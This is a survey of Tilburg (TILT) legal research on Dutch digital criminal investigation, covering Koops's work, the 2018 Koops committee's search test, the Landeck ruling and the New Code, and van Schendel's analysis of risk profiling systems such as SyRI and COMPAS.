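# Tilburg (TILT) research on AI in criminal justice, predictive policing and digital investigation

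## Criminal investigation law and Koops's early work on cybercrime

The Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) is a research institute within Tilburg Law School in the Netherlands. Its work on criminal justice concerns the law that binds the police when they gather data, search computers and use software to decide whom to watch. Two researchers stand out, Bert-Jaap Koops and Sascha van Schendel. Koops, Professor of Regulation and Technology, studied mathematics and literature before taking a doctorate in law, and Tilburg University lists his main fields as cybercrime, cyber-investigation, privacy and data protection. He sat on the advisory board of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, from 2009 to 2017, and chaired a government committee on digital investigation in 2018. Van Schendel came to the subject later and writes on risk profiling, which ranks people, groups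 or places by the likelihood of crime. Most of this work is legal analysis based on statutes, judgments and case studies.

### How Dutch law controls investigators

In Dutch criminal procedure, the more an investigation power intrudes on someone's life, the higher the official who must approve it. A police officer may take minor steps alone, relying on the general description of the police task in the Police Act. Heavier measures, such as following a suspect for weeks, require an order from a public prosecutor. The heaviest, including telephone taps and most searches of homes, need advance authorisation from the investigating judge (*rechter-commissaris*), who supervises the investigation and normally takes no part in the trial. In his chapter *Applying undercover investigative methods online*, Jan-Jaap Oerlemans, a Leiden-trained specialist in cybercrime law, calls this a "scale of gravity",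 in which statutory detail and procedural safeguards increase with the interference with privacy.

The scale puts into practice Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere only if doing so has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights also requires that people be able to find the law and foresee roughly how the authorities will use it. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial, including the presumption of innocence, equality of arms (a reasonable chance for the defence to contest the prosecution's case) and, through the Court's case law, the privilege against self-incrimination. Article 8 applies even if the police never charge anyone, whereas Article 6 mostly helps people who face a charge and offers little to someone the police watch for a year and then leave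 alone.

A second division is between collecting data and using it. The Code of Criminal Procedure governs collection, while the Police Data Act (*Wet politiegegevens*) governs how the police store, analyse and share data they already hold. The Police Data Act implements the Law Enforcement Directive (EU Directive 2016/680), which sets data protection rules for police and criminal justice authorities. An investigating judge who authorises a search therefore decides whether the police may take the data, but the Police Data Act governs how analysts use it later. The main outside check on those analysts is the data protection authority.

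### The "crime society"

Koops set out the theoretical argument in *Technology and the crime society* (2009), published in *Law, Innovation and Technology*. Koops's *Law, Technology, and Shifting Power Relations* (2010) restated the argument and supported it with Dutch, American and British cases.

On this account, criminal law used to respond to single incidents after the event, as a last resort, and is becoming a first resort that works beforehand and covers everyone. The change begins with people leaving far more traces than they did twenty years earlier, partly because phones and payment terminals record things that once went unrecorded, and partly because laboratories can now read old kinds of trace (four or five body cells are enough for a DNA profile). Networks link these traces, which can produce information about a person from other people's data, as when the police find a suspect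 through a relative's DNA. Governments preoccupied with risk, especially after the attacks of September 2001, gave investigators access to these stores of data and built their own. By 2007 the DNA database for England and Wales held up to four million profiles, around six percent of the population, and some came from victims, witnesses and volunteers. The state therefore holds files on people it suspects of nothing in particular, and treats citizens, in Koops's phrase, as "prima facie risk objects".

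The safeguards did not change as investigation powers shifted towards prevention. They operate mainly at trial and are meant to prevent rare and terrible mistakes, above all the conviction of an innocent person. A preventive system often makes small mistakes, such as holding a passenger at an airport for some hours because of a wrong entry on a blacklist. These can add up. Koops cites a Dutch man, Mr K., whom government databases listed for over thirteen years as a serious drug criminal because an addict had used his identity. Officials kept stopping him at Schiphol Airport, he had trouble getting a mortgage, and thirty-five armed officers searched his home, after which his neighbours shunned him and he moved.

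The same gap appears as a problem of sequence in Koops's *Criminal law and Cyberspace as a Challenge for Legal Research* (2012). Lawyers think of criminal justice as a crime followed by an investigation, a trial and a sentence. Data-driven policing often starts with a broad group of "interesting people" and ends with an administrative decision, or with officers disrupting whatever they think is coming. Koops concludes that the trial can no longer be the main touchstone of legal protection. Under Dutch law, for example, a criminal court can exclude evidence or reduce a sentence when investigators break the rules, but only if a prosecutor brings the case.

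Koops's remedies seem closer to auditing than to criminal procedure. He proposes that independent supervisors regularly audit whether policies and practices are fair. He also wants people to have an easy-to-use complaint procedure with "teeth", and generous compensation for minor injustices. The criminal justice system should build "organized distrust" into its structure, he argues, and engineers should build legal rules into the technology. The case of Mr K. suggests why a complaint procedure needs binding force. The National Ombudsman condemned the government for failing to clear his record, but an ombudsman in the Netherlands can only make recommendations.

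Koops also describes a more radical alternative from the literature, which gives up on limiting the data and instead tries to let citizens watch those who watch them. He treats the choice between the two approaches as open, though both are hard to picture inside a police force.

One of the weaker parts of Koops's argument is his use of Michel Foucault's Panopticon, a prison whose inmates discipline themselves because a guard might be looking at any moment. Koops writes that digital citizens cannot help but be aware of the government's gaze. In a footnote to the same article, he concedes that awareness of data surveillance may be fairly low, though he expects it to rise. This weakens the comparison, because an inmate who doesn't know about the guard has no reason to behave. Koops also chooses not to measure how much technology itself caused, so he cannot separate the effect of databases from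 that of harsher penal politics. His argument about small, frequent errors is stronger because it doesn't depend on people's awareness of surveillance or on a theory of causation.

### Reading the open internet

Three practical problems illustrate the difficulty investigators have in applying rules for streets, houses and paper to digital material. These problems are not confined to hacking cases, since ordinary crime, as Koops argued in 2012, increasingly has an online element. Kooijmans and Mevis likewise did not limit their report on information technology in Dutch criminal procedure to cybercrime.

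Koops studied police use of public online material for VIRTUOSO, a European research project on platforms for "open-source" intelligence, meaning intelligence from publicly available material. *Politieonderzoek in open bronnen op internet* (Koops, 2012) covers Dutch law, and *Police investigations in Internet open sources* (Koops, 2013) adds European law. In both, Koops argues that the police may not read a suspect's public posts simply because anyone else may. Collecting public material with technical tools often interferes with privacy, so it needs a statutory basis clear enough for citizens to understand what the police are doing.

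Strasbourg case law supports this. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court held that even public information can fall within private life once the authorities systematically collect it and keep it on file. In the chapter *The right to privacy and digital investigative methods*, Oerlemans looks for further guidance in the cases on storing personal data in advance and on watching people in physical space.

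Dutch police can rely on their general police task only for minor intrusions, according to Oerlemans and Koops. Anything more requires a special investigation power. Koops thought that open-source work would often go further than a minor intrusion, and that the police would then need a prosecutor's order for systematic observation or systematic gathering of intelligence. An investigation is systematic (*stelselmatig*) if it can foreseeably give a more or less complete picture of certain aspects of someone's private life. Parliament and the courts developed factors for judging this, including how long, how often, where and how intensively the police watch, and whether they use a technical device. An officer can look once at a public profile without an order, but would probably need one to run a program that copies a suspect's posts every day. Koops added that such tools must meet the requirements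 of the Dutch decree on technical devices, so that nobody can tamper with the results and others can audit them.

The factors fit digital investigation badly, as Koops himself says of rules made for physical space. Duration is a fair measure of intrusion when a detective has to stand outside a house, but not when software can gather ten years of posts in a minute. Place is also difficult to apply. In December 2011, in a case about forged tax returns, the district court in The Hague held that a woman had no reasonable expectation of privacy in her back garden, because anyone could see the garden chairs at issue on Google Earth. By that reasoning, each new tool that becomes popular slightly reduces the area in which people can expect privacy.

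The police position has some merit, because an officer cannot know at the outset what a search will turn up, and requiring a prosecutor to approve every hour of browsing would be a poor use of prosecutors' time. The word "foreseeably" helps somewhat, since it bases the test on what the officer could expect at the start. The 2018 committee later centred its proposals on the same test.

A prosecutor's order does not help when the police are not investigating an offence. Officers who scan social media for signs of a riot are keeping public order. In March 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned that a police intelligence unit doing this lacked a proper legal basis and might have to stop part of its work, according to DutchNews' *Police going too far in monitoring potential rioters, AP says* (2026). The government has responded with a bill that would let the police collect online information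 when there are signs of trouble, under the supervision of mayors. The Dutch human rights council has strong reservations about the bill because of its effects on privacy and the freedom to demonstrate. DutchNews (2026) reported that the draft had gone to the Council of State, which advises on legislation. When Koops examined the general police task in 2012, it was already too weak a legal basis for much of this work.

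### Is a computer a thing or a place?

In Dutch law, the authority needed for a search depends on the place. Investigators normally need the investigating judge to search a home and only a prosecutor to search most other premises, while an officer may search a car. For a long time, the same rules applied to computers found in those places. An officer could decide to search a laptop holding ten years of letters and photographs if it was in a car, but normally needed the investigating judge if the same laptop was in a home.

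Koops, Conings and Verbruggen (2016) trace how this came about in *Zoeken in computers naar Nederlands en Belgisch recht* ("Searching computers under Dutch and Belgian law"), written for the Dutch-Flemish criminal law association. A government commission advised in 1987 that data are not a "good" in criminal law and so cannot be stolen or seized as a bicycle can. It also recommended explicit rules on searching computers. Parliament accepted the first point in the Computer Crime Act of 1993 but saw no need for the second. The government reasoned that the power to search a house was wide enough and that officers could copy data there just as they copied fingerprints. The Act did add a few related powers, including one to search a connected network. A separate power to search premises to record data followed in 2006, but little else changed.

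As telephones became computers and people moved their files to the cloud, the old distinctions between stored and moving data, and between documents and conversations, became less clear. Koops and colleagues argue that amending individual articles of the law is not enough, and ask why the law singles out computers. The reason may be that computers hold so much data, or that they are replacing the house, the café and the letter as the centre of people's lives. "Computer" may also be just a convenient drafting term for several ways of gathering data.

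If a computer is an object, lawful seizure largely justifies inspecting it. If it is an environment in which someone lives, entering it resembles entering a home, and the same protection should apply wherever the device is. The second part of the study explores this idea as a "digital home right" (*digitaal huisrecht*). The analogy is limited because a home has a front door and an address, while a phone gives access to an employer's server and several other people's conversations. It may also protect too much, since many devices contain nothing intimate. The Dutch definition of a computer at the time was already problematic in some cases. It required a device that stores, processes and transmits data "electronically", which would exclude quantum computers, according to the study.

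The data may also be stored in another country, which makes the matter worse. Around 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to the United States, tricked them into giving up their passwords and used these to enter computers in Russia. An American court found no breach of Russian law, but Russia filed charges against the FBI officials. Koops used the case to show how far states disagree about sovereignty online. The 2016 study proposes that jurisdiction should depend partly on where the person is, not just on where the data are. This can work when investigators know who and where their suspect is, but in cybercrime cases they often don't.

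### Ordering a suspect to decrypt

Strong encryption can make a lawful search useless. Dutch law lets investigators order someone who knows how to undo a computer's security to do so, unless that person is the suspect. In his 2012 study *Het decryptiebevel en het nemo-teneturbeginsel*, Koops examined whether developments since 2000 called for ending that exemption. *Nemo tenetur* refers to the privilege against self-incrimination, which means that nobody has to help convict themselves.

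An important distinction comes from *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), in which the European Court tied the privilege to respect for the will of an accused person to remain silent. The privilege does not extend to material that exists independently of that will, such as blood samples or documents that the police seize under a warrant. Encrypted files seem to be that kind of material, since they were on the disk before anyone gave an order, but a password in someone's memory does not. An order to type in the password without telling it to anybody is harder to classify. The police receive only files that already existed, yet the suspect has shown by his own act that he controls the device. In *Funke v. France* (1993), moreover, the Court found a violation where customs officers had a man fined to make him hand over bank records that they believed to exist but could not find, so the privilege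 can apply even to documents that already exist.

Supporters of decryption orders point to victims and to evidence that investigators cannot get any other way. Opponents doubt that the orders would work on the suspects they are meant for. Britain punishes refusal with up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency, so a suspect whose files would bring a ten-year sentence has a reason to refuse. Someone who has really forgotten a password also faces punishment. The Dutch government included a decryption order for suspects in a draft computer crime bill in 2013 but dropped it before the bill reached parliament.

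Biometric locks later gave police a way around the problem. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that police had pressed a handcuffed suspect's thumb onto his phone to unlock it, because this required no statement or active help from him. A suspect's protection therefore depends to some extent on how he chose to lock his phone, which is hard to defend in principle.

### Sweetie 2.0

In 2013 staff at the children's charity Terre des Hommes posed in chat rooms as Sweetie, a computer-generated girl, to identify adults seeking webcam sex with children. In the project's next stage, Sweetie 2.0, software would hold the conversations. Koops edited *Sweetie 2.0: Using Artificial Intelligence to Fight Webcam Child Sex Tourism* (2019) with Simone van der Hof, Ilina Georgieva and Bart Schermer.

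One question is whether anybody commits an offence when there is no child. Many sexual offences include the victim's age as an element, and a program has no age. Prosecutors could charge an attempt, but Dutch doctrine does not punish an attempt on something that could never have been a victim, as in the textbook example of shooting a corpse. In 2013 the court of appeal in The Hague acquitted a man of grooming because the supposed minor was an adult police officer. Parliament extended the grooming offence from March 2019 to cover contact with someone who poses as a child, including a "virtual creation". The argument for the change is that the adult's intention and the danger to the next child are the same whether or not this child is real. The argument against it is the concern raised in Koops's 2009 article, because the state now punishes a person for what he was prepared to do, before he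 has harmed anyone.

It is also unclear which investigation power applies. A brief exchange in a public chat room might fall under the general police task, which according to *Applying undercover investigative methods online* may cover non-systematic information gathering. A long conversation that draws out a person's identity and habits looks like systematic information gathering, which requires a prosecutor's order. That power also requires suspicion of an offence, but the software has to start talking before it has a suspect. Dutch law measures intrusion person by person, so a thousand simultaneous conversations could each count as minor, and no rule addresses their combined intrusion. A charity has no investigation powers.

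Entrapment is the last of the three. Under a Dutch Supreme Court rule from 1979, the police may not bring a suspect to commit acts other than those he already intended. The European Court similarly asks whether officers stayed essentially passive, and in *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998) it found the trial unfair because they had not. Police may use bait, and Dutch courts have accepted an unlocked bicycle left out for thieves. Whether a chatbot entrapped someone would depend on who made contact, who first mentioned sex or money, and whether the program pressed on when the other person hesitated. Software has one advantage over an undercover officer, because it can keep a complete record for the defence to examine, but it can also repeat a badly written prompt in every conversation.

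## The 2018 Koops committee and the new Dutch rules for digital searches

The Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure dates from 1926. In February 2017, the government published a draft of its successor's rules on criminal investigation. The draft referred to "seizing" data, although Parliament had accepted in 1993 that data are not a "good". It also required a prosecutor's order for every examination of a phone or computer, however small. Critics objected to the concept of seizing data and to how the draft divided authority.

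On 4 April 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court issued three judgments, together called the smartphone ruling. The Court held that an officer who has lawfully seized a phone may search it without further approval if the intrusion on privacy is minor. The officer needs approval if the search counts as systematic, in the sense already used for observation. The Court pointed to the prosecutor as the authority for such searches and to the investigating judge for very intrusive ones. Practitioners generally preferred this approach to the draft.

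The minister then appointed a committee chaired by Koops, through a decree published in the Staatscourant as *Instellingsbesluit Commissie modernisering opsporingsonderzoek in het digitale tijdperk* (2017). The Koops committee, as it is usually called, had to advise whether the proposed powers would last, whether "seizure" of data was workable, and whether the smartphone ruling called for changes to the draft. In June 2018 it made 72 recommendations in its report, *Regulering van opsporingsbevoegdheden in een digitale omgeving* (2018) ("Regulating investigation powers in a digital environment").

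The report is the work of a mixed committee, not a TILT paper. Its members came from the police, the special investigation services, the prosecution service, the bar, the courts, the ministry and Leiden University. They represented conflicting interests and could not agree on who should authorise what. Koops sought a reasonable compromise, and the report records the main dissents.

Some committee members relied on the "digital home right", an idea Koops had explored in 2016, to argue that every smartphone search should require the investigating judge's authorisation. Others wanted to require it only for data under professional privilege, such as messages to a lawyer. The committee thought the first proposal too strict and the second too lax. It also doubted that anyone could write a legal definition separating smartphones from less revealing devices.

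The committee agreed with the critics about seizure, finding the term confusing and without advantages when applied to data. It proposed a single power to "examine" data, which covers both reading and copying.

### The three-level test

Dutch law used to attach a level of protection to each power, on the assumption that a house search reveals a lot and a car search little. The Koops committee thought this assumption was failing. Investigators can learn about someone's home life from a smart energy meter without entering the house, while a telecom tap may catch nothing more than two appliances exchanging status messages. The committee therefore proposed one abstract test for all powers in a digital environment:

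- If the use of a power is not systematic, a police officer may act alone.
- The use of a power is systematic if it is reasonably foreseeable beforehand that a more or less complete picture of certain aspects of someone's private life may emerge. This normally requires a prosecutor's order.
- The use of a power is intrusively systematic if it is reasonably foreseeable beforehand that an intrusive picture of someone's private life may emerge. This requires authorisation from the investigating judge, and the investigation must urgently need it.

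"Systematic" here has little to do with its everyday meaning, since a single online search can qualify. The word "certain" means that it is enough for a search to reveal one part of a person's life more or less completely, such as their contacts as a teacher or as a member of a mosque.

A picture of someone's private life is intrusive if it is either deep or broad. It is deep if it shows an essential part of that life more or less completely. The committee linked "essential" to identity and the freedom to be oneself unobserved, and compared it with the "biographical core" of personal information in Canadian case law. Health, sex, religion, politics and ethnicity often belong here, but the committee did not equate depth with legally sensitive data. A photograph of two men kissing reveals little if everybody knows they are gay, but a great deal if one of them is a footballer who lives publicly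 as straight.

A picture is broad if it shows a considerable part of someone's private life, usually by combining several aspects such as family, work, sport and nights out. The committee did not specify how many aspects are needed. A very complete picture of two may be enough, while a sketchier picture of three may not be. The committee drew on the "mosaic theory" from American cases on GPS tracking, in which judges reasoned that a month of someone's movements reveals more than the separate journeys do.

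Foreseeability depends on what an investigator should reasonably expect before the search, given the search plan and the case file, not on what the search finds. In one of the committee's examples, police search two weeks of a shoplifter's messages on a prosecutor's order and find one about treatment for a sexually transmitted disease. The search remains lawful because nobody could have expected that message. But if a find suggests that more such material is likely, the police must take this into account before they continue, and may need approval from a higher authority.

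Under this rule, a lawful search does not become unlawful because of something the police could not have foreseen. The rule also gives them some reason to plan vaguely, since a suspect who challenges the search has to show what an officer should have foreseen. The committee answered that the less targeted a search is, the more likely it is to reach a higher level.

The judge must always be involved if officers can foresee that they will read privileged data. The committee discussed other fixed factors at length but found none that required the judge in every case. It expected the judge's involvement to remain exceptional, though it warned that growing amounts of data would strain prior authorisation in the longer term.

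### One phone at three levels

The following case combines several of the committee's separate examples. Police arrest a woman on suspicion of selling ecstasy and seize her phone. A customer has already shown the police messages from his dealer, and an officer scrolls to the date of those messages to check whether her phone sent them. The intrusion is minor because the officer reads only a few private messages and the police already know what they say, so the officer needs no order.

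The team then wants to use software to search the phone for traces of dealing, including in her browsing history. This will probably reveal information about several parts of her life, so the search is systematic and the prosecutor must order it. It is not intrusively systematic, because a search for pages connected with drugs is unlikely to expose anything essential about her.

Suppose the police also know from a wiretap in another case that she works as an escort and seems to sell drugs to her clients. They want to search her contacts to find buyers. The contact list may be far smaller than the browsing history, but it would foreseeably reveal who has paid her for sex, and those names could come out in later prosecutions. The search is now intrusively systematic and requires the investigating judge's authorization. This requirement mainly protects her clients, whom the police do not yet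 suspect of anything.

Under this test, a search by software can also require less authorisation than a search by hand. If police look for photographs of a graffiti tag, a reliable image-matching program may go through the whole photo library without making the search systematic, because an officer sees only the matches. An officer who scrolls through several months of photographs by hand needs a prosecutor's order. This difference makes sense as long as the program produces few false matches, but an officer on the street can hardly judge whether it does.

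Some of the committee's other classifications are less convincing. It says obtaining a suspect's bank records is not normally intrusively systematic, because payments give a fairly superficial picture of many aspects of life. But a year of payments can show where someone shops, travels, worships and gets medical treatment, which is close to the committee's description of a broad picture.

Members also disagreed about who should authorise copying a device. They agreed that making a full copy is in principle more than a minor intrusion, even if nobody has read it, because the police can then search everything repeatedly. Some still wanted officers to be able to make copies on their own authority and need a prosecutor's order only to examine them. The committee kept the requirement of a prosecutor's order for both steps, with exceptions for nearly empty devices and for copies made only to preserve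 the data. It would relax the rule if the police could technically restrict a copy to one investigation and destroy it afterwards.

### "System says so"

Recommendation 3 concerns decisions by investigators, prosecutors or judges who rely on automated data analysis. The Law Enforcement Directive prohibits decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing, unless the law provides safeguards that include human intervention. The Koops committee thought human intervention a weak safeguard in the long run. As algorithms improve, the people involved will find it harder to form their own judgment and will rely on the result. Prosecutors can then approve decisions without being able to explain why they are right.

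The committee therefore put more weight on explainability, the requirement that someone can state the grounds for a decision and others can contest them. Forensic investigators already keep a "chain of custody", a record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. The committee wanted a comparable "chain of arguments" for the use of investigation powers and the assessment of evidence.

Criminal procedure already contains such a requirement implicitly, because prosecutors and judges have to give reasons. The committee worried that they would come to say only that a system produced the result and that the system is reliable, which it called "system says so". A good overall success rate does not establish that a result is right in a particular case, which also depends on the data used to train the system, the data fed into it in that case and how it presents the outcome.

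The committee gives the example of a program that selects eight lines from 50,000 lines of chat. Those lines make the suspect look guilty, but the same chats may contain eight others that suggest the opposite. The judge can therefore get a false impression even if every selected line is genuine. Equality of arms thus requires the prosecution to account for how the lines were selected. Explaining the algorithm would probably not be enough. The defence also needs to search the other 49,992 lines, or it cannot show what the program left out.

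This problem soon arose in practice. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators obtained a very large number of messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals. Defence lawyers in the resulting Dutch trials asked for access to more than the messages in their clients' files.

In the body of its report, the committee wrote that it seems important to put an explicit explainability requirement in the Code, since data protection law does not cover decisions on evidence, sentencing or conditional release. But the committee only recommended that the legislator consider such a requirement. Automated analysis in general was outside its assignment.

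### Doubts about the test and the *Landeck* ruling

Some committee members accepted the test for phones and laptops but hesitated to extend it to all covert powers and to orders for data held by third parties. They argued that a personal device can quickly give a sharp picture of its owner, whereas observation or location tracking usually gives a partial one. They thought the test was so abstract for those powers that neither the police nor citizens would know how it applied.

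Other members replied that these powers can also produce an intrusive picture, though rarely, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The majority view prevailed, with a promise of detailed examples in the explanatory memorandum and guidelines. Such examples help with common cases, but an officer with an unusual case still has to predict how a judge will later describe the search. Oerlemans's *Beschouwing rapport Commissie-Koops* (2018) reviewed the report for a journal devoted to the reform of the Code.

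The committee took only general principles from the European Court of Human Rights, because the Court decides case by case and often years late. The Court's leading judgment on GPS tracking, for example, dates from 2010 and concerns a device that police used in the mid-1990s. This is a fair reason not to copy old judgments into a new code, but the committee's approach also left open whether authorisation by a prosecutor was compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

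In *Digital investigation powers and privacy*, Hirsch Ballin and Galič (2021) examined the case law that the committee had set aside. They found that the Court generally expects a judge's warrant for digital searches and does not seem to exempt less intrusive searches. The Court also considers the seriousness of the offence and whether the warrant sets reasonable limits. It had not yet ruled on searching a smartphone during an arrest, so the Dutch system was not clearly in breach. But the government had not tested the new rules against the recent judgments in its draft explanatory note.

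The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on police access to phones on 4 October 2024, in *CG v Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (C-548/21). Austrian customs officers had found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel, and the police seized the addressee's phone. They tried several times to unlock it, without authorisation from a prosecutor or a judge and without telling him. They failed, but the Court held that even an attempt to access the phone's data fell under the Law Enforcement Directive.

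The Court allowed phone searches for less serious crimes too, but it required national law to define the offences or categories of offence precisely enough and to ensure proportionality. If access risks a serious interference with fundamental rights, a court or independent administrative body must review it beforehand, except in properly justified urgent cases. A Dutch prosecutor cannot be that independent body. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), a case about telephone records, the Court had already held that a prosecutor who directs the investigation and may later bring the charges is not neutral enough.

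On 18 March 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court adjusted its framework for searches of smartphones and similar devices. An officer may still conduct a search that is expected to intrude on privacy only to a limited extent. A more intrusive search now needs prior authorisation from the investigating judge, except in urgent cases. The prosecutor still leads the investigation and applies to the judge, but can no longer approve such a search alone. In the illustration above, the software search for traces of dealing would now need the judge's authorisation.

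Much of the committee's reasoning remains usable. Courts still have to separate minor intrusions from greater ones based on what was foreseeable beforehand. *Landeck* does not directly govern powers such as following a suspect in the street, where a prosecutor's order can still suffice. For phone searches, however, the committee's expectation that the judge would rarely be involved no longer holds, and the distinction between systematic and intrusively systematic searches matters much less.

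### The New Code

The Senate adopted the new Code of Criminal Procedure (the New Code) on 24 February 2026. According to Oerlemans and Kobari (2024), in *Cybercriminaliteit en opsporing*, its rules on investigation are largely based on the committee's report. The examination of data is central to these rules, and the systematic test determines much of how authority is divided. Searches of devices, the collection of data from open sources and searches of connected networks each have a specific statutory basis. The Innovation Act of 2022 had already introduced network searches from devices the police already held on a trial basis, after the committee urged quick action on them.

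The draft of the New Code followed the committee in letting a prosecutor order a systematic search of a device. Courts will have to apply *Landeck* because EU law takes precedence over a national code, but officers who read only the Code could be misled. The New Code also seems to contain no general duty to explain decisions based on automated analysis. If so, a defendant faced with eight selected lines must rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons, the right to a fair trial and data protection law, much as in 2018.

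The New Code's planned starting date of 1 April 2029 is in serious doubt. On 12 May 2026 the Dutch advisory council on government IT projects concluded that, on the current approach, the systems would not be ready for the whole Code by then. It blamed late legislation, uncertain IT projects at the police and the prosecution service, and weak coordination. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid responded in *Beleidsreactie advies Adviescollege ICT-toetsing inzake ICT-aanpassingen invoering nieuw Wetboek van Strafvordering* (2026), a letter to the Senate of 30 June. The prosecution service had told the ministry that it could not realistically work with the Code by April 2029, and had asked for a substantial delay. The police still aimed to be ready for a large part of the Code.

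In June 2026 the text of the New Code was still not final. One supplementary act was before the House of Representatives and another was out for consultation. The organisations involved had asked for at least three years to prepare once the wording was stable. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid was studying whether to introduce the Code in stages and hoped to finish in the autumn. It also acknowledged that the costs would exceed the 2021 estimate of about €450 million.

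Delay particularly affects the committee's design because in 2018 the committee did not think it could foresee technology much beyond 2030. It expected the New Code to take effect in 2023 or 2024 at the earliest. A start in April 2029 would leave little of the period it thought it could foresee, and a substantial postponement would leave none. Until the New Code takes effect, the 1926 Code remains in force, and the rules for searching a phone come largely from *Landeck* and the Supreme Court.

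## Risk profiling and predictive policing: van Schendel's research and the law since 2019

The Koops committee mostly considered what the police may do once they have a suspect or a device. Automated analysis also affects who becomes a suspect, which Sascha van Schendel studied in her doctoral research at Tilburg. In a 2019 paper she defines risk profiling as categorising or ranking people or groups by the risk they pose to other people's security or to national security, using correlations and probabilities drawn from combined or aggregated data. The risk is usually that someone will commit a crime or reoffend. The resulting decision is sometimes automated, but her definition does not require this.

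Some profiles concern a person the authorities already know, and can inform decisions on bail, probation, sentencing or whether to seize a phone. The best-known example is COMPAS, an American program that judges, probation officers and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged his sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score. Van Schendel's *The Challenges of Risk Profiling Used by Law Enforcement* (2019) quotes the questions he put to the US Supreme Court. He asked whether relying on the score violated due process, because he could not test the accuracy of a proprietary program and because, he said, the program considered gender and race. The Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

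Other profiles rank places. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System divides a map into squares, predicts which crime is likely in each square and at what time of day, and updates these predictions every 14 days. It began in Amsterdam and spread to other cities. Van Schendel points out that such a map indirectly profiles the people who live in each square, although a burglar who breaks in there may well live elsewhere.

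A third use starts without a suspect and searches a large dataset for people who fit a profile. Her main example is the Dutch system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "System Risk Indication"), which the government used from 2014 to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and violations of labour law.

### How SyRI selected people

The Hague District Court's judgment that ended SyRI, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), contains the fullest public description of the system. A project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to link their files. The law allowed seventeen categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education, pensions and benefits, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside the list.

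A data-processing foundation merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Software then compared the coded records with a risk model. Each indicator carried points, with more for rarer circumstances, and a record that reached a preset cut-off became a "potential hit". The foundation decoded the hits and passed them to analysts at the social affairs inspectorate, who looked for false positives and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister issued a risk report for each of these cases, which could stay in a register for two years.

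The state kept the actual indicators secret but gave some illustrations. One was a pair of benefit recipients who were registered at different addresses but lived together. Another was someone with several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood who registered several vehicles within a short time. The second is legal and could easily have an innocent explanation.

Van Schendel's 2019 paper says the flags went to the police or prosecutors, who then decided whether to investigate. The court described a narrower role, in which neither the police nor the prosecution service could request a SyRI project or supply data for one, but both could obtain risk reports on request if they needed them for their statutory tasks. SyRI was therefore a welfare system that could provide information for a criminal investigation, and it is weaker evidence about everyday policing than the paper implies. It was also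 used less than its reputation suggests, with the court counting five projects under the SyRI legislation. The state confirmed that it had used the system only in "problem" districts.

### Errors, proxies and late safeguards

A profile describes a group, but most members lack some of the features in the profile. It will therefore flag some people wrongly (false positives) and miss some offenders (false negatives). Van Schendel makes this point without numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 people are offenders, and that a profile flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 400 offenders and 4,975 innocent people. Only 7.4 percent of the 5,375 people flagged are offenders, and the profile misses 100 offenders.

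A flagged person in this example is still about fifteen times as likely to be an offender as someone picked at random. That helps an inspectorate decide which files to open, but it is a poor reason to search someone's house. The share of flagged people who are offenders also depends on how common the offence is. With 5,000 offenders among the 100,000, it would be about 46 percent. Profiles therefore do worst with rare crimes such as terrorism. Van Schendel notes that these are also the crimes where agencies most fear missing someone and so tolerate more false alarms.

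Her second concern is discrimination. A police force can leave ethnicity out of its data and still use postcodes or income, which may be proxies for it. Predictions can also reinforce themselves. If officers have stopped one ethnic group more often, arrest records will make its neighbourhoods look more criminal, police using the map will send more patrols there, and the patrols will make more arrests.

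Discrimination is hard to measure, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups. A court then has to decide which kind of equality the law requires, even if race is banned as an input.

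Van Schendel's remaining objection builds on Koops's 2009 argument that safeguards are concentrated around the trial. Risk profiling happens before there is a suspect, so no judge is involved yet. If the police arrest someone because of a bad profile and release them the next morning, that person may never see a judge. Legal remedies also mostly belong to individuals, whereas a profile treats people as members of a group that may exist only in the data. People don't know that they belong to a group such as "people with two garages and a new van", so they don't organise to complain.

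Hans Lammerant and Paul De Hert had already proposed a firmer limit in *Predictive profiling and its legal limits* (2016). They read the case law on privacy as ruling out screening that intrudes on large parts of the population without distinction, and they argue that profiling needs some link to concrete facts to be legitimate. This goes further than van Schendel's 2019 paper because it limits which profiles the state may run, whatever it discloses about them. But benefit fraud often leaves no concrete fact to notice until somebody compares two files, and a strict version of the test would rule out that comparison. A looser version might accept a known pattern of fraud in one sector, but a determined ministry could probably always find a pattern.

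### The case for transparency

In 2019, Van Schendel proposed transparency towards the people a profile affects. They should first become aware that profiling is taking place, and then receive an explanation of how it led to a decision so that they can contest it.

People need to know they have been profiled before they can question it, as a policing project in Roermond, in the south of the Netherlands, illustrates. Police there used cameras and sensors to score passing cars for the likelihood that the people inside were travelling pickpockets or shoplifters. Critics called this automated ethnic profiling and objected that officers misused the Road Traffic Act to stop the cars that were flagged. Drivers who think they are in an ordinary traffic check have no reason to ask whether they were profiled.

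In van Schendel's view, having to explain a flag also makes police officers more careful, because they must check which data went into it and how much each item counted. This counters automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. She therefore supported an explicit legal duty to explain profiling, much like the one the Koops committee had asked the legislator to consider.

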